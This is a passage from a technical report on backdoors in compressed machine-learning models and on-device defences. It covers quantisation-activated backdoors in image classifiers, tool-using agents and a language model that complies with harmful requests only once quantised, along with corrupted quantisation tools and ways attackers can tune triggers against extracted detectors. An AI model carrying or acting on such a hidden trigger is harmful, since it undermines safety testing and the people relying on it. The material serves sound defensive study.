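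An operator should therefore scan a language model before and after giving it safety training. The first scan can reveal a backdoor that later training would make more precise and harder to find, and the second checks for any backdoor introduced by the data added since. Neither scan covers the compressed version that goes onto a device, because quantisation can activate a backdoor that was dormant at full precision.

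## What happens to backdoors and defences when a model is shrunk for a device?

The camera company can scan a downloaded model in the cloud, but its cameras run a compressed version. Compression changes almost every weight, and it happens after most of the company's tests. Ordinary backdoors usually survive compression, and some backdoors stay inactive until compression activates them.

### How rounding changes the weights

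Quantisation replaces each weight w with the nearest value on a coarse grid. With b bits per weight, a common version is

Q(w) = s · clamp(round(w ÷ s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1)

s = max|w| ÷ (2^(b−1) − 1)

Here s is the step between neighbouring grid values, and clamp keeps the result within the range that b bits can store. If the largest weight in a layer is 0.70, the step is 0.70 ÷ 127 ≈ 0.0055 at 8 bits and 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1 at 4 bits.

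| Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 |
| 0.33 | 0.331 | 0.3 |
| 0.26 | 0.259 | 0.3 |
| −0.12 | −0.121 | −0.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.0 |

No weight moves by more than half a step, which is 0.05 at 4 bits and less than 0.003 at 8 bits. An 8-bit model needs a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one. According to *Quantization*, a documentation page for the machine learning software PyTorch, hardware typically performs 8-bit calculations two to four times as fast as 32-bit ones.

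These small errors mostly cancel out, so the model keeps what it has learned, including any backdoor. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, measured this with ResNet-18, an image network of about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They put a small white square in the corner of 10% of the training images and changed the labels of those images.

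| Dataset | Measure | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | Attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |

On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits did far more harm to the model's normal performance than to the backdoor.

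### Did 8-bit quantisation blind the detectors?

Pandey and Ye also ran five detectors on each version of the two models: Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, spectral signatures, a count of inactive neurons based on fine-pruning, and STRIP, which checks individual inputs while a model is in use. They report that the detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to 0% at 8 bits, and conclude that quantisation neutralised every defence they tested.

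The 20% represents two detections in ten tests, both by Neural Cleanse. The other four detectors found nothing even at full precision, so their results can't show how quantisation affects them. Pandey and Ye attribute these failures to using standard settings without tuning, but the design of the test may be a better explanation. According to their protocol, each detector received the model and a set of clean images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned training examples, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs, but a set of clean images contains neither.

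Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest change that puts every picture in that class. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, the change for the attacker's class had a size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1. This gives an anomaly index of about 2.9, above the usual threshold of 2. On the 8-bit model, the size was exactly 27.9 for all ten classes, so no class stood out.

Pandey and Ye argue that rounding creates flat regions where the search has no slope to follow. But their 8-bit method probably changed very little of the model. They used PyTorch's dynamic quantisation function, which converts some kinds of layer in advance and leaves the rest unchanged. The function does not support convolution layers, which make up almost all of ResNet-18. In the PyTorch forum post *Cannot quantize nn.Conv2d with dynamic Quantization*, babak_hss tried to convert a convolution layer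 this way and found it unchanged. *How could I quantize models recursively*, another post on the forum, reports that only the final layer of a larger ResNet changed.

If the same thing happened here, the function rounded 5,120 of the CIFAR-10 model's 11 million weights, or about 0.05%. That would explain why clean accuracy and attack success were the same at 8 bits as at 32. It would also make it unlikely that rounding erased every difference between the classes.

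Blocked gradients are a more likely cause of the ten identical sizes. Neural Cleanse needs the gradient to find changes that would make the model choose the target class. PyTorch's quantised layers support only the forward pass, so a quantised final layer would stop the gradient from passing back through the model to the pattern. The penalty on large changes does not depend on the model, so it would still work. Guided only by that penalty, the search would shrink the pattern in the same way for every class and produce the same size each time. The published numbers fit this explanation well, and rerunning the code could confirm it.

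The 4-bit test was sounder. Pandey and Ye rounded the weights in every convolution and linear layer, then stored the rounded values as ordinary 32-bit numbers, which let gradients through. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, the only case where rounding changed the whole network and left it usable. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, where the anomaly index for the attacker's class fell to about 0.5 and at least one innocent class needed a smaller change than the attacker's class did. But that model's accuracy had dropped to 52.7%, too low for practical use.

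An operator can use the same technique to scan a quantised model. The operator copies the rounded weights into a full-precision version of the network and runs the detector on that copy. Neural Cleanse changes the input image, not the weights, so it needs no gradient for the rounding of weights. Many devices also round the values passed between layers, and the operator then has to approximate the gradient at those points in the copy.

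Pandey and Ye advise operators to scan before quantising. This is enough for an ordinary backdoor, because the backdoor is already active in the original model and the detector works as well as it ever does on that model. It doesn't help a company that downloads an already quantised model. It also fails when the original behaves normally and the backdoor appears only in the quantised version.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until quantisation

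Many different weights round to the same value. In the 4-bit example above, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. An attacker who controls training can therefore move a weight anywhere within that range without changing the quantised model.

Suppose a trigger activates four inputs to a neuron, each with a value of 1 and a weight of 0.26. Their weighted sum is 1.04. Rounding to 4 bits changes each weight to 0.3, which raises the sum to 1.2. If the next layer responds only to sums above 1.1, the trigger works at 4 bits but has no effect at full precision. In a normally trained model, some rounding errors are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. The attacker trains the model so that the errors add up when the trigger is present, while both versions behave normally on inputs without it.

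In *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), backdoor triggers in CIFAR-10 models worked 9% to 29% of the time at full precision and 96% to 100% of the time after 4-bit quantisation. At the lower full-precision rates, the trigger may have had almost no effect, because a sound model puts about a tenth of CIFAR-10's test images in any given class. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) showed that TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile, two standard tools for putting models on phones, could activate such backdoors in models that had passed inspection. The attacker usually has to control the training run, as the publisher of a checkpoint does. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works through poisoned data, which would extend the threat to companies that train their own models.

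An 8-bit rounding step is one-eighteenth the size of a 4-bit one, which gives the attacker less room, but 8-bit models are still not safe. In *Nearest is Not Dearest*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) reproduced three attacks on ResNet-18, and all three worked at least 99% of the time at 8 bits on CIFAR-10.

The most recent work concerns AI agents, which people often quantise to run on their own computers. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) studied models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters that operate software tools. At full precision, none of the triggered test inputs produced the attacker's action. After quantisation, 76% to 100% did, depending on the model and the action. Each figure is for whichever of three formats worked best for the attacker, so a user who picked another format might have been safer.

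In a demonstration with a 9-billion-parameter model, Liu and Yan ran two copies of a service from the same file. One loaded the weights at 16 bits and behaved normally. The other converted them to 4 bits while loading and carried out the attacker's action in every test. A developer who checked only the first copy would have missed the attack.

### Corrupted quantisation tools

An attacker can also corrupt the program that quantises the model instead of the model itself. The original model is then clean, so scanning it cannot reveal the attack. Companies often use free software or pay an outside service for this step, and the ultralytics incident described earlier shows how somebody can slip code into a trusted package.

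*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a quantisation tool that plants a backdoor by rounding some weights in the wrong direction. It chooses weights that matter for the backdoor and have little effect on normal accuracy. The attacker doesn't need the training data, because users routinely give such tools a few hundred images for calibration, the step that sets the range of values the quantised model must represent.

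| Network and dataset | Bits | Accuracy with an honest tool | Accuracy with the corrupted tool | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 96.4% | 97.3% | nearly 100% |
| Small vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

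At 8 bits, the attack on ResNet-18 was either weak or easy to notice by comparing accuracy before and after quantisation. That comparison would not have revealed the attack on the vision transformer, a type of image network that has more trainable weights in each layer.

The company can partly check the conversion tool's output. If the tool uses plain nearest rounding, no weight should move more than half a step unless it was clamped to the allowed range. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.33 should become 0.3, not 0.4. A short, independently written program can test every weight in seconds. But some legitimate tools round certain weights the other way to preserve accuracy, and this check can't distinguish that from tampering. The company would then have to repeat the conversion with the same settings, using a copy of the tool from a source it trusts, and compare the files.

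### Pruning and low-rank compression

Pruning shrinks a model by removing weights or whole neurons that seem to contribute little. Whether this removes a backdoor depends on which ones are removed. Fine-pruning, the repair method described in the previous section, targets neurons that are inactive on clean photographs. Ordinary pruning for a device is not designed to target them, so it may leave the backdoor's neurons in place.

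Even fine-pruning is unreliable against dormant backdoors. Li and colleagues applied it to full-precision models before quantising them. On CIFAR-10, attacks still worked 85% to 100% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 97%, and accuracy fell by 7 to 14 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since a dormant backdoor may not rely on any neuron that looks unusual at full precision.

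Pruning can activate a backdoor too. Yulong Tian and colleagues showed that an attacker can train a model to behave normally until somebody prunes it. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) found that low-rank compression can also activate backdoors. This method replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones, which discards the finer detail.

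Evans and Tanner also proved how far compression must move the weights before it can change an answer. Let m be the gap between the model's highest score on an input and its second highest, and let K be the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. To change the predicted class, the total change in the weights, Δ, must satisfy

‖Δ‖ ≥ m ÷ (√2 · K)

If m is 4 and K is 10, any change smaller than about 0.28 is harmless for that input. This limit is useful for inputs the company has, but it can't rule out a dormant backdoor in general, because the company doesn't have the triggered input and so can't calculate m for it.

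### Does a student inherit its teacher's backdoor?

In distillation, the small student model is trained only on the large teacher model's outputs, so what it inherits depends largely on which inputs the teacher is given. If the company distils a backdoored teacher using only clean photographs, none of them contains a yellow square, so the student is not trained directly on the teacher's response to it.

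If the company uses its million web photographs for distillation and 250 of them contain the trigger, a backdoored teacher labels the people in those 250 as dogs, and the student learns to do the same. Correcting the photographs' labels beforehand would not help, because the student learns from the teacher's labels instead. A clean teacher would label most of the 250 as people, replacing the attacker's false labels with correct ones.

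Attackers can design a backdoor to survive distillation even when the inputs are clean. In 2021, Yunjie Ge and colleagues trained a teacher alongside a stand-in student and adjusted the trigger until the student responded to it too. The backdoor then carried over to students with different network designs. In 2023, Junyuan Hong and colleagues found that backdoors could also pass to students that learned from synthetic or unrelated images, which companies use when they don't have the teacher's training data.

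Language models can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, provided that both models had started from the same base model. The preference was general, not a backdoor activated by a trigger, but the result suggests that filtering the teacher's answers for suspicious content may not be enough.

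Distillation can also be used to repair a backdoored model. In neural attention distillation, both teacher and student start as copies of the suspect model, so the results are weak evidence about a small student trained from scratch. Li and colleagues used this method on dormant backdoors before quantisation, with 5% of the training set as clean labelled data. It reduced the success rates of two of the three attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 1% and 7%. Against the third attack at 8 bits, it cut the success rate to 7% but also cut accuracy from 85% to 40%.

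It therefore seems safer to start a new student model from random weights and teach it with trusted photographs than to compress a suspect model directly. The company would still have to test the student before and after quantising it.

### Changing how the weights round

A dormant backdoor depends on particular weights rounding in particular directions, so several defences try to disturb that pattern. EFRAP, the method in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, writes the rounded weight as

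Q(w) = s · (⌊w ÷ s⌋ + r)

The brackets mean rounding down, and r is either 0 or 1. Ordinary quantisation sets r to whichever value gives the nearer grid point. EFRAP favours the opposite choice, especially for weights with large rounding errors. An attacker can exploit these weights the most, and reversing their rounding adds the least error. For example, a weight of 0.26 lies almost halfway between 0.2 and 0.3, so rounding it down instead of up adds little error.

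In one 4-bit test, flipping weights on this basis alone cut the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, but it also cut accuracy from 81% to 51%. EFRAP therefore has a second goal of keeping each layer's output on clean images close to that of the full-precision model. With both goals and a term that pushes each r towards 0 or 1, accuracy was 85% and the attack success rate was 2%.

Across three attacks at two precisions on CIFAR-10, EFRAP cut attack success rates from at least 96.7% to at most 2.8%, and accuracy rose every time. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose because removing the backdoor frees capacity for the model's real task. The method needs clean, unlabelled images equal in number to 1% of the training set, and took about seven minutes on one graphics processor. For the camera company that means 10,000 photographs, which it could take with its own cameras. Li and colleagues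 also tried a backdoor designed to work even when the rounding is reversed. It succeeded 98.6% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of only some weights.

Later tests were less favourable. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, found one case on CIFAR-10 in which an attack still worked 47.5% of the time after EFRAP. On MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, a 4-bit attack on Tiny-ImageNet still worked 38.6% of the time after EFRAP and 36.7% after a related method, layer-wise activation correction. That method adjusts the quantised model until each layer's activations match those of the original, and was developed by Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*.

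Adding random noise to the weights before quantising takes the least work. The noise pushes some weights across a rounding boundary, so they no longer round as the attacker planned. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* recommends this as an easy preventive measure. In one 8-bit test by Yang and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 cut attack success from 97.5% to 6.8% with almost no loss of accuracy. Ten times as much noise left attack success at 43% and lowered accuracy by five points. In a 4-bit test, even the best noise level they tried left the attack working 97% of the time. This may be because the rounding steps are wider at 4 bits, so small noise pushes few weights across a boundary.

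Yang and colleagues' own method, QVec, treats the change caused by quantisation as a direction that leads towards the bad behaviour, and moves the model the other way first. This kind of addition and subtraction with whole sets of weights is called task arithmetic. The operator calculates

δ = Q(W) − W

W′ = W − α · δ

and then quantises W′. With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.26 that would have become 0.3 moves to 0.248 and becomes 0.2. A weight of 0.33 moves to 0.339 and still becomes 0.3. In general, a weight changes its rounding when its original error is more than s ÷ (2 × 1.3), or about 0.38 of a step. If errors are evenly spread, that is 23% of the weights. QVec thus reverses the weights with the largest errors, much as EFRAP does, but nothing in the formula protects the output of each layer.

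QVec cut the success rate of one 8-bit attack on CIFAR-10 from 98.2% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. It also worked on a language model that had learned to insert a chosen keyword into its answers after quantisation. In one 4-bit format, the keyword appeared in 89% of answers before the correction and 0.07% after it, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 38.9% to 31.9%. Choosing α is also a problem. Yang and colleagues look for values that preserve accuracy, then pick the one with the lowest attack success rate if they have examples of the attack, which a real operator seldom has.

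### ReQOR

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, keep the rounded weights and add a small correction to each layer's output. They studied language models in which quantisation itself activates the bad behaviour, without any trigger in the prompt. In one version, a model that refuses harmful requests at full precision complies with them once somebody quantises it. ReQOR has four steps:

1. Run 50 ordinary prompts through the quantised model, and record the inputs to each layer.
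2. Give the same inputs to the full-precision version of that layer, and subtract one output from the other.
3. Find the directions in which these differences are largest.
4. Restore the full-precision output along those directions only.

If B holds the chosen directions, the corrected output for an input z is

f(z) = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z)) · B · Bᵀ

Here f_Q is the quantised layer and f_F the original. For these layers, the operator can calculate the correction in advance and store it as two thin tables of numbers, so the device doesn't need the original weights. The low-rank form, which keeps 32 directions per layer, raised average memory by about 3.2%, from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB. Keeping every direction raised it to 4.90 GiB, which would defeat much of the purpose of quantising.

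On the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one attack made the quantised model comply with 82% of harmful requests. Both forms of ReQOR cut this to 0%, but so did weight noise, QVec and two other defences, QuantGuard and FlipGuard, so this result alone is no reason to prefer ReQOR. The defences did differ on MMLU, where the quantised model scored 60.7% without a defence, 62.4% with low-rank ReQOR and 55.2% with QVec.

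The methods also differed against an attack that inserts a few extremely large weights, which stretch the grid so much that many other weights round to zero. The attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 66% with QVec, 59% with noise, 7% with low-rank ReQOR and 0.3% with full ReQOR. Changing the rounding direction may help little when the grid is distorted.

ReQOR only partly stopped some attacks. One attack still made a 1.5-billion-parameter model refuse about 11% of harmless requests. Seo and colleagues did not test an attacker who hides the differences on ordinary prompts, which would be the obvious response to this defence.

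| Defence | Data | Gradients | Knowledge of the attack | Extra memory on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFRAP | Clean images equal to 1% of the training set, no labels | Yes, one layer at a time | None | None |
| Weight noise | None to apply it | No | Helps to choose the noise level | None |
| QVec | A small validation set | No | Helps to choose α | None |
| ReQOR, low-rank | 50 ordinary prompts | No | None | About 3.2% |

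Of the four, only ReQOR also adds computation to every query. Its correction adds about 3% more multiplications for a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs. The other three produce an ordinary quantised file. EFRAP is the best starting point for the camera company because it has worked on image classifiers and does not require guessing about the attack.

All four defences need the full-precision model and assume that its behaviour is good. If the original already contains an active backdoor, ReQOR would restore it. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) likewise describes this family of methods as difficult to extend to ordinary backdoors. The four defences also do not help if the attacker controls the quantisation tool, a case that Yang and colleagues explicitly exclude.

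### Testing every file that ships

The company therefore has to scan the original for ordinary backdoors and then test each compressed file separately. Passing at 8 bits is weak evidence that a model is safe at 4 bits, and two 4-bit formats can round the same weight differently. Yang and colleagues note that even small changes in rounding or scaling can decide whether an attack works. The company must run each test after any repair, with the same tool and settings as the release.

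Comparing clean accuracy before and after compression takes little effort and would have exposed some of the corrupted tools. The company can search for backdoor triggers on a full-precision copy of the rounded weights, after confirming that the copy gives the same answers as the quantised file. With a language model, it should repeat the safety tests on the quantised version, since a model that complies with 82% of harmful requests would fail them. Microsoft's scanner uses only forward passes, so it could still run on a quantised model that blocks gradients.

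If the company ships three formats and makes a new release every month, it has to scan four versions each time, including the original. At 30 million forward passes per scan, that is 1.44 billion a year, about 40% of what the light check uses on a million cameras. Each format the company drops saves 360 million forward passes a year.

Some programs quantise a model only when the user loads it, as in Liu and Yan's demonstration. The publisher then doesn't know which format will run, so whoever chooses the format has to do the test.

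## What can the device do for itself?

Tests in the cloud have to search for a trigger that the defender has never seen. Once a camera is in use, however, the attacker must put the trigger in front of it for the attack to work. The camera can therefore check each image for a trigger as it arrives, if it has the time, memory and battery power.

### Blending the input with other images

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) take advantage of triggers that work on any picture. If a camera blends an ordinary photograph of a van with pictures of a dog, a tree and a bus, the model's answer changes from blend to blend. If the photograph contains a yellow square and the model has the matching backdoor, the answer is "dog" almost every time. The check has four steps:

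1. Blend the incoming image with N clean images, chosen at random from a stored set.
2. Run the model on each blend and record the probability it gives to every class.
3. Calculate the average entropy, H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂(yₙᵢ), where yₙᵢ is the probability of class i for blend n.
4. Flag the image if H is below a threshold.

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one class and 1 when it is split evenly between two. The formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether all the blends get the same answer. Confident predictions and matching answers usually occur together, because an even blend of a van and a dog leaves the model unsure unless a trigger determines its answer.

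The operator can set the threshold using only clean images, by measuring their entropy and picking a value that, say, 1% of them fall below. With N = 100 and a 1% threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images in each test on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and missed 1.85% of triggered images in one test on handwritten digits.

A 1% false alarm rate means ten false alarms a day for a camera that handles 1,000 images, and ten million a day for the fleet. The computation is a bigger problem. If one forward pass takes 30 milliseconds, 100 blends take

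100 × 0.03 = 3 seconds per image

At 10 millijoules per pass, the battery that lasted 3,600 days in the earlier example would last 36 days. The camera would also have to store the images it uses for blending. A hundred uncompressed pictures of 224 by 224 pixels take up about 15 MB, three times the size of the 5 MB model in that example.

Three seconds is acceptable for a face-recognition lock used a few times a day, or for a mains-powered camera whose alerts can arrive slightly late. It is far too slow for an autonomous vehicle, which must combine its sensor readings and reach a decision within 100 milliseconds, according to *Edge Intelligence on Command*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu (Kuchida, 2025).

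A device can save work by checking only the answers an attacker would want. The lock needs to check an answer only when that answer would open it. The security camera can skip images it classifies as "person", because it sends an alert for those anyway.

Fewer blends may also be enough. On traffic signs, Gao and colleagues needed only ten, which added 6.1 milliseconds to a 4.6-millisecond forward pass. The added time was this short because a server's graphics processor ran the ten passes as one batch. A small processor that handles one image at a time would still need 0.3 seconds to run ten passes of the 30-millisecond model.

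Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) extended the method from pictures to text and audio. With text, for example, the device can replace random words and see whether the answer changes.

### How well does STRIP work against newer attacks?

Like Neural Cleanse, STRIP has difficulty detecting a trigger that affects only some classes. If the yellow square works only on people, it may stop working once the camera blends the person with a van, and the entropy then looks normal. Gao and colleagues tested such a backdoor and concluded that STRIP could not reliably detect it unless the defender already had some triggered images.

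Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, compared STRIP with their own detector on nine attacks. They measured AUC, this time for telling triggered images from clean ones. Some of their results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | STRIP | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a small white square | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| IAD, a trigger that differs from image to image | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| WaNet, a slight warping of the whole image | 0.46 | 0.92 |
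| TaCT, a trigger that affects only some classes | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Average of all nine attacks | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. STRIP's score on BadNets is surprisingly low, given that its developers reported no errors on CIFAR-10. However, they used different triggers and a different network, and blending may have made the small square too faint for this model to recognise. On traffic signs, STRIP scored 0.95 against the same attack.

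TED++ runs the image through the model once and records the output of every layer. At each layer, it compares that output with those of a few clean photographs and measures how close the nearest photograph from the predicted class is. If a trigger makes the model classify a person as a dog, the picture typically starts far from the dog photographs in the early layers and ends up among them in the later ones, while a picture of a real dog follows a steadier path. TED++ flags images whose path differs too much from those of clean photographs.

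Le and colleagues used only five clean photographs per class. The camera company would need 500, which one person could check in under an hour and a half at ten seconds each. But the camera has to store the layer outputs for all of them. If those come to 100,000 numbers per photograph at 8 bits each, they take up 50 MB, ten times the size of the model. The method uses less battery power than STRIP but more memory, so it suits a phone better than a small sensor.

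### Detectors timed on small hardware

*CLEANN* (Javaheripi, Samragh and colleagues, 2020) presents a detector designed for embedded devices. It learns to rebuild small patches of clean images from a limited set of basic patterns. A trigger often contains sharp detail that those patterns reproduce badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a suspicious area, which the device can blank out. A similar check on the features just before the final layer is meant to detect triggers made from ordinary objects.

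Setting up CLEANN took 11 to 51 seconds on a graphics processor and required unlabelled clean images equal to at most 1% of the training set. It cut attack success to between 0% and 1.7% in five tests. It processed 11 images a second on the central processor of an embedded board, or about 91 milliseconds per image. For a model that takes 30 milliseconds per image, that is equivalent to about three extra forward passes. The tests covered only two early kinds of attack, and an attack that slightly warps the whole image might not leave the sharp detail that CLEANN detects.

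*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes HTell, which checks the model itself and needs no images. The check took 83 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, a credit-card-sized computer, and 12 milliseconds on a desktop graphics processor. In a test with triggers designed to make poisoned and clean features look alike, HTell identified 87 of 88 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones.

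The device would run HTell once after each update, which with monthly releases would take about one second of computing a year. That is little enough that the company could run it on every camera as well as in the cloud. But a false alarm rate of 3 in 88 is high for a fleet. All the cameras run the same file, so a false alarm would probably appear on all of them at once. An alarm on only one camera would suggest that its file has changed.

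### Correcting the input instead of rejecting it

Once a detector flags an image, the device still has to do something. A camera can alert its owner, but a car cannot ignore a road sign because it has a suspicious sticker on it. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, try to recover the correct answer. They found that a trigger often shifts a model's features in much the same direction whatever the picture shows. If b is an estimate of that shift and x the features of a flagged image at some layer, the device calculates

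x̃ = x − b

and runs the rest of the network on x̃. It estimates b by comparing flagged images with 100 clean ones, and by measuring how the features of flagged images change when it blurs the pictures and alters their colours, which tends to weaken the trigger.

The estimate improves with each flagged image. In one test on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger, the model classified 5% of triggered images correctly without the repair, 23% when the repair was based on only one flagged image, and 86% by the tenth. Across 21 combinations of attack, network and dataset, accuracy by the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%. The repair would therefore be a weak defence against a burglar who has to fool the camera only once, unless the company shared the estimate between cameras. The repair took 11 to 27 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with about 1.4 seconds or more for a method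 that redraws the image with a generative model. The repair also relies on a separate detector, and if the detector flags a clean image by mistake, the repair may cause the model to misclassify it.

Another approach is to remove the trigger from the picture before the model receives it. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) compared this with retraining on real factory robots. The researchers trained two robot arms from recorded demonstrations, five of which they had poisoned. When a common workshop object was in view, the arm dropped the item it was carrying. The backdoor worked in 8 to 10 of every 10 trials, and the arms completed their normal tasks about as often when the object was absent.

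The defence separates the objects that matter for the task from the rest of the workspace. It then finds background areas that strongly influence the model and overwrites those pixels. On a sorting task with the trigger in view, the results were:

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, least | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, medium | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Fine-tuning, most | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
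| Online cleaning | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five trials are very few, since a defence that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about once in every 20 sets of trials. The last row is also puzzling, because one successful attack and five completed tasks add up to more than five trials. Either the two figures come from separate trials, or the robot completed the task after dropping something.

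Zhang and colleagues also counted how many tasks an arm completed in ten minutes. With the defence running on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots and vehicles, the number fell from 32 to 29. On a desktop graphics card it rose from 31 to 32, which suggests that a difference of one is due to chance. The loss of three tasks on the Jetson, about 9%, might be partly chance too. The arm is presumably moving for most of each 20-second cycle, so the count is a poor measure of how long the defence takes per image. A Jetson is also much more powerful than the processor in a battery-powered camera.

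Even with enough power, the method would not suit the security camera. It assumes the trigger is in the background, but the yellow square is on the person the camera is supposed to recognise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could put the trigger on an object the robot handles.

### What an attacker can do with a model on a phone

Another weakness of checks on a device is that the attacker can often study them. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, collected 38,387 apps and extracted 89 models from them. They cite earlier research showing that most apps store their models without encryption or any other protection. Anyone who downloads such an app can read the model's structure and weights, and sometimes the names of its classes.

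Wei and colleagues used this access to rebuild trainable copies of the models, plant backdoors using images they had gathered themselves, without needing the original training data, and convert the copies back into files the apps could load. The copies kept the original network structure, whereas an earlier attack had added an extra branch that an inspector could notice. The triggers were nearly invisible and different for every image.

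Reading a model is much easier than replacing one on somebody else's phone. To replace it, an attacker has to control the phone, tamper with an update or persuade the owner to install an altered app. Verifying the model's signature on the device would block many such replacements, but an attacker who controls the whole phone can switch off that check and any detector.

Read access alone is still useful to an attacker. If the app includes STRIP, the same package contains its threshold and perhaps its blending images. The attacker can then test triggers against STRIP on their own machine and use only those it fails to detect, as they could with a copy of a data filter.

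### Sending suspicious inputs to the cloud

The company can run a stronger check on its own servers, out of the attacker's reach. The camera runs a lightweight detector and uploads only the images it flags, and a larger system classifies them again. That system must not share the camera's backdoor, so it should not start from the same checkpoint or be trained on the same suspect photographs.

If each camera flags 1% of its images, the fleet uploads ten million a day, or 3.65 billion a year. Classifying them with a voting ensemble of 50 models takes about 180 billion forward passes a year. That is half as many as the cameras use for ordinary classification, and about 1% of what running the ensemble on every camera would take. At 200 KB per image, each camera uploads 2 MB a day. People could not review the images instead, since at ten seconds each, one day's uploads would take almost 28,000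 hours.

The second check helps only with the images that reach it, so if the detector on the camera misses half of the triggered images, the cloud never receives that half.

Uploading also gives up some of the benefits of running the model on the device, which include faster answers, greater privacy and less exposure to attacks over the network (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, 2026). With these figures, the company would receive ten pictures a day from each household, nearly all of them false alarms showing ordinary life. Kuchida notes that laws such as Europe's GDPR and the US health privacy law HIPAA restrict what companies can do with personal data. The smallest devices may not be able to upload safely. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a survey of microcontrollers, the tiny processors in many sensors, which found that TLS, the standard encryption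 for internet traffic, needs too much computation for them.

The company must also decide what the camera does when it can't reach the cloud. If the camera relies on its own model's answer, a burglar can avoid detection by wearing the yellow square and jamming the wireless signal. If it waits until the connection returns to send an alert for every flagged image, the burglar may already be gone. A local siren would avoid the delay, but with ten false alarms a day, few owners would keep it switched on.

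An attacker could also hold up printed patterns to make cameras flag thousands of images and overload the service. Dang and colleagues recommend light filtering near the device, traffic limits at the gateway, and heavier processing on servers. They also advise a fallback for safety-critical systems, such as returning to an earlier version of the model.

### Combining updates from devices

Images that cameras send back for training can carry poison into the next release. If a backdoored model labelled them, it would pass on its backdoor, as in distillation. The company should therefore keep flagged images out of the training data until a person or a different model has labelled them, and run its usual filters on the rest.

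In federated learning, the server receives only changes to the weights and has no images to filter. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) names this as one reason such attacks are harder to trace. Normally the server averages the changes, which lets one device have a huge effect. Suppose five cameras propose changing a weight by 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 5.00. The average is 1.08, although four of them agree on about 0.1. Three common rules limit the damage:

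- **Median.** The server takes the middle value for each weight, here 0.11.
- **Trimmed mean.** It discards the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, which also gives 0.11.
- **Krum.** It measures the distance between every pair of complete updates and keeps the one closest to its nearest neighbours. Peva Blanchard and colleagues introduced this rule in 2017.

The server does all the extra work, so the devices use no more battery power than before. For a model with a million weights, each round of training takes roughly:

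| Rule | 100 devices | 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 million additions | 10 billion additions |
| Median or trimmed mean | 660 million comparisons | 130 billion comparisons |
| Krum | 5 billion multiplications | 50 trillion multiplications |

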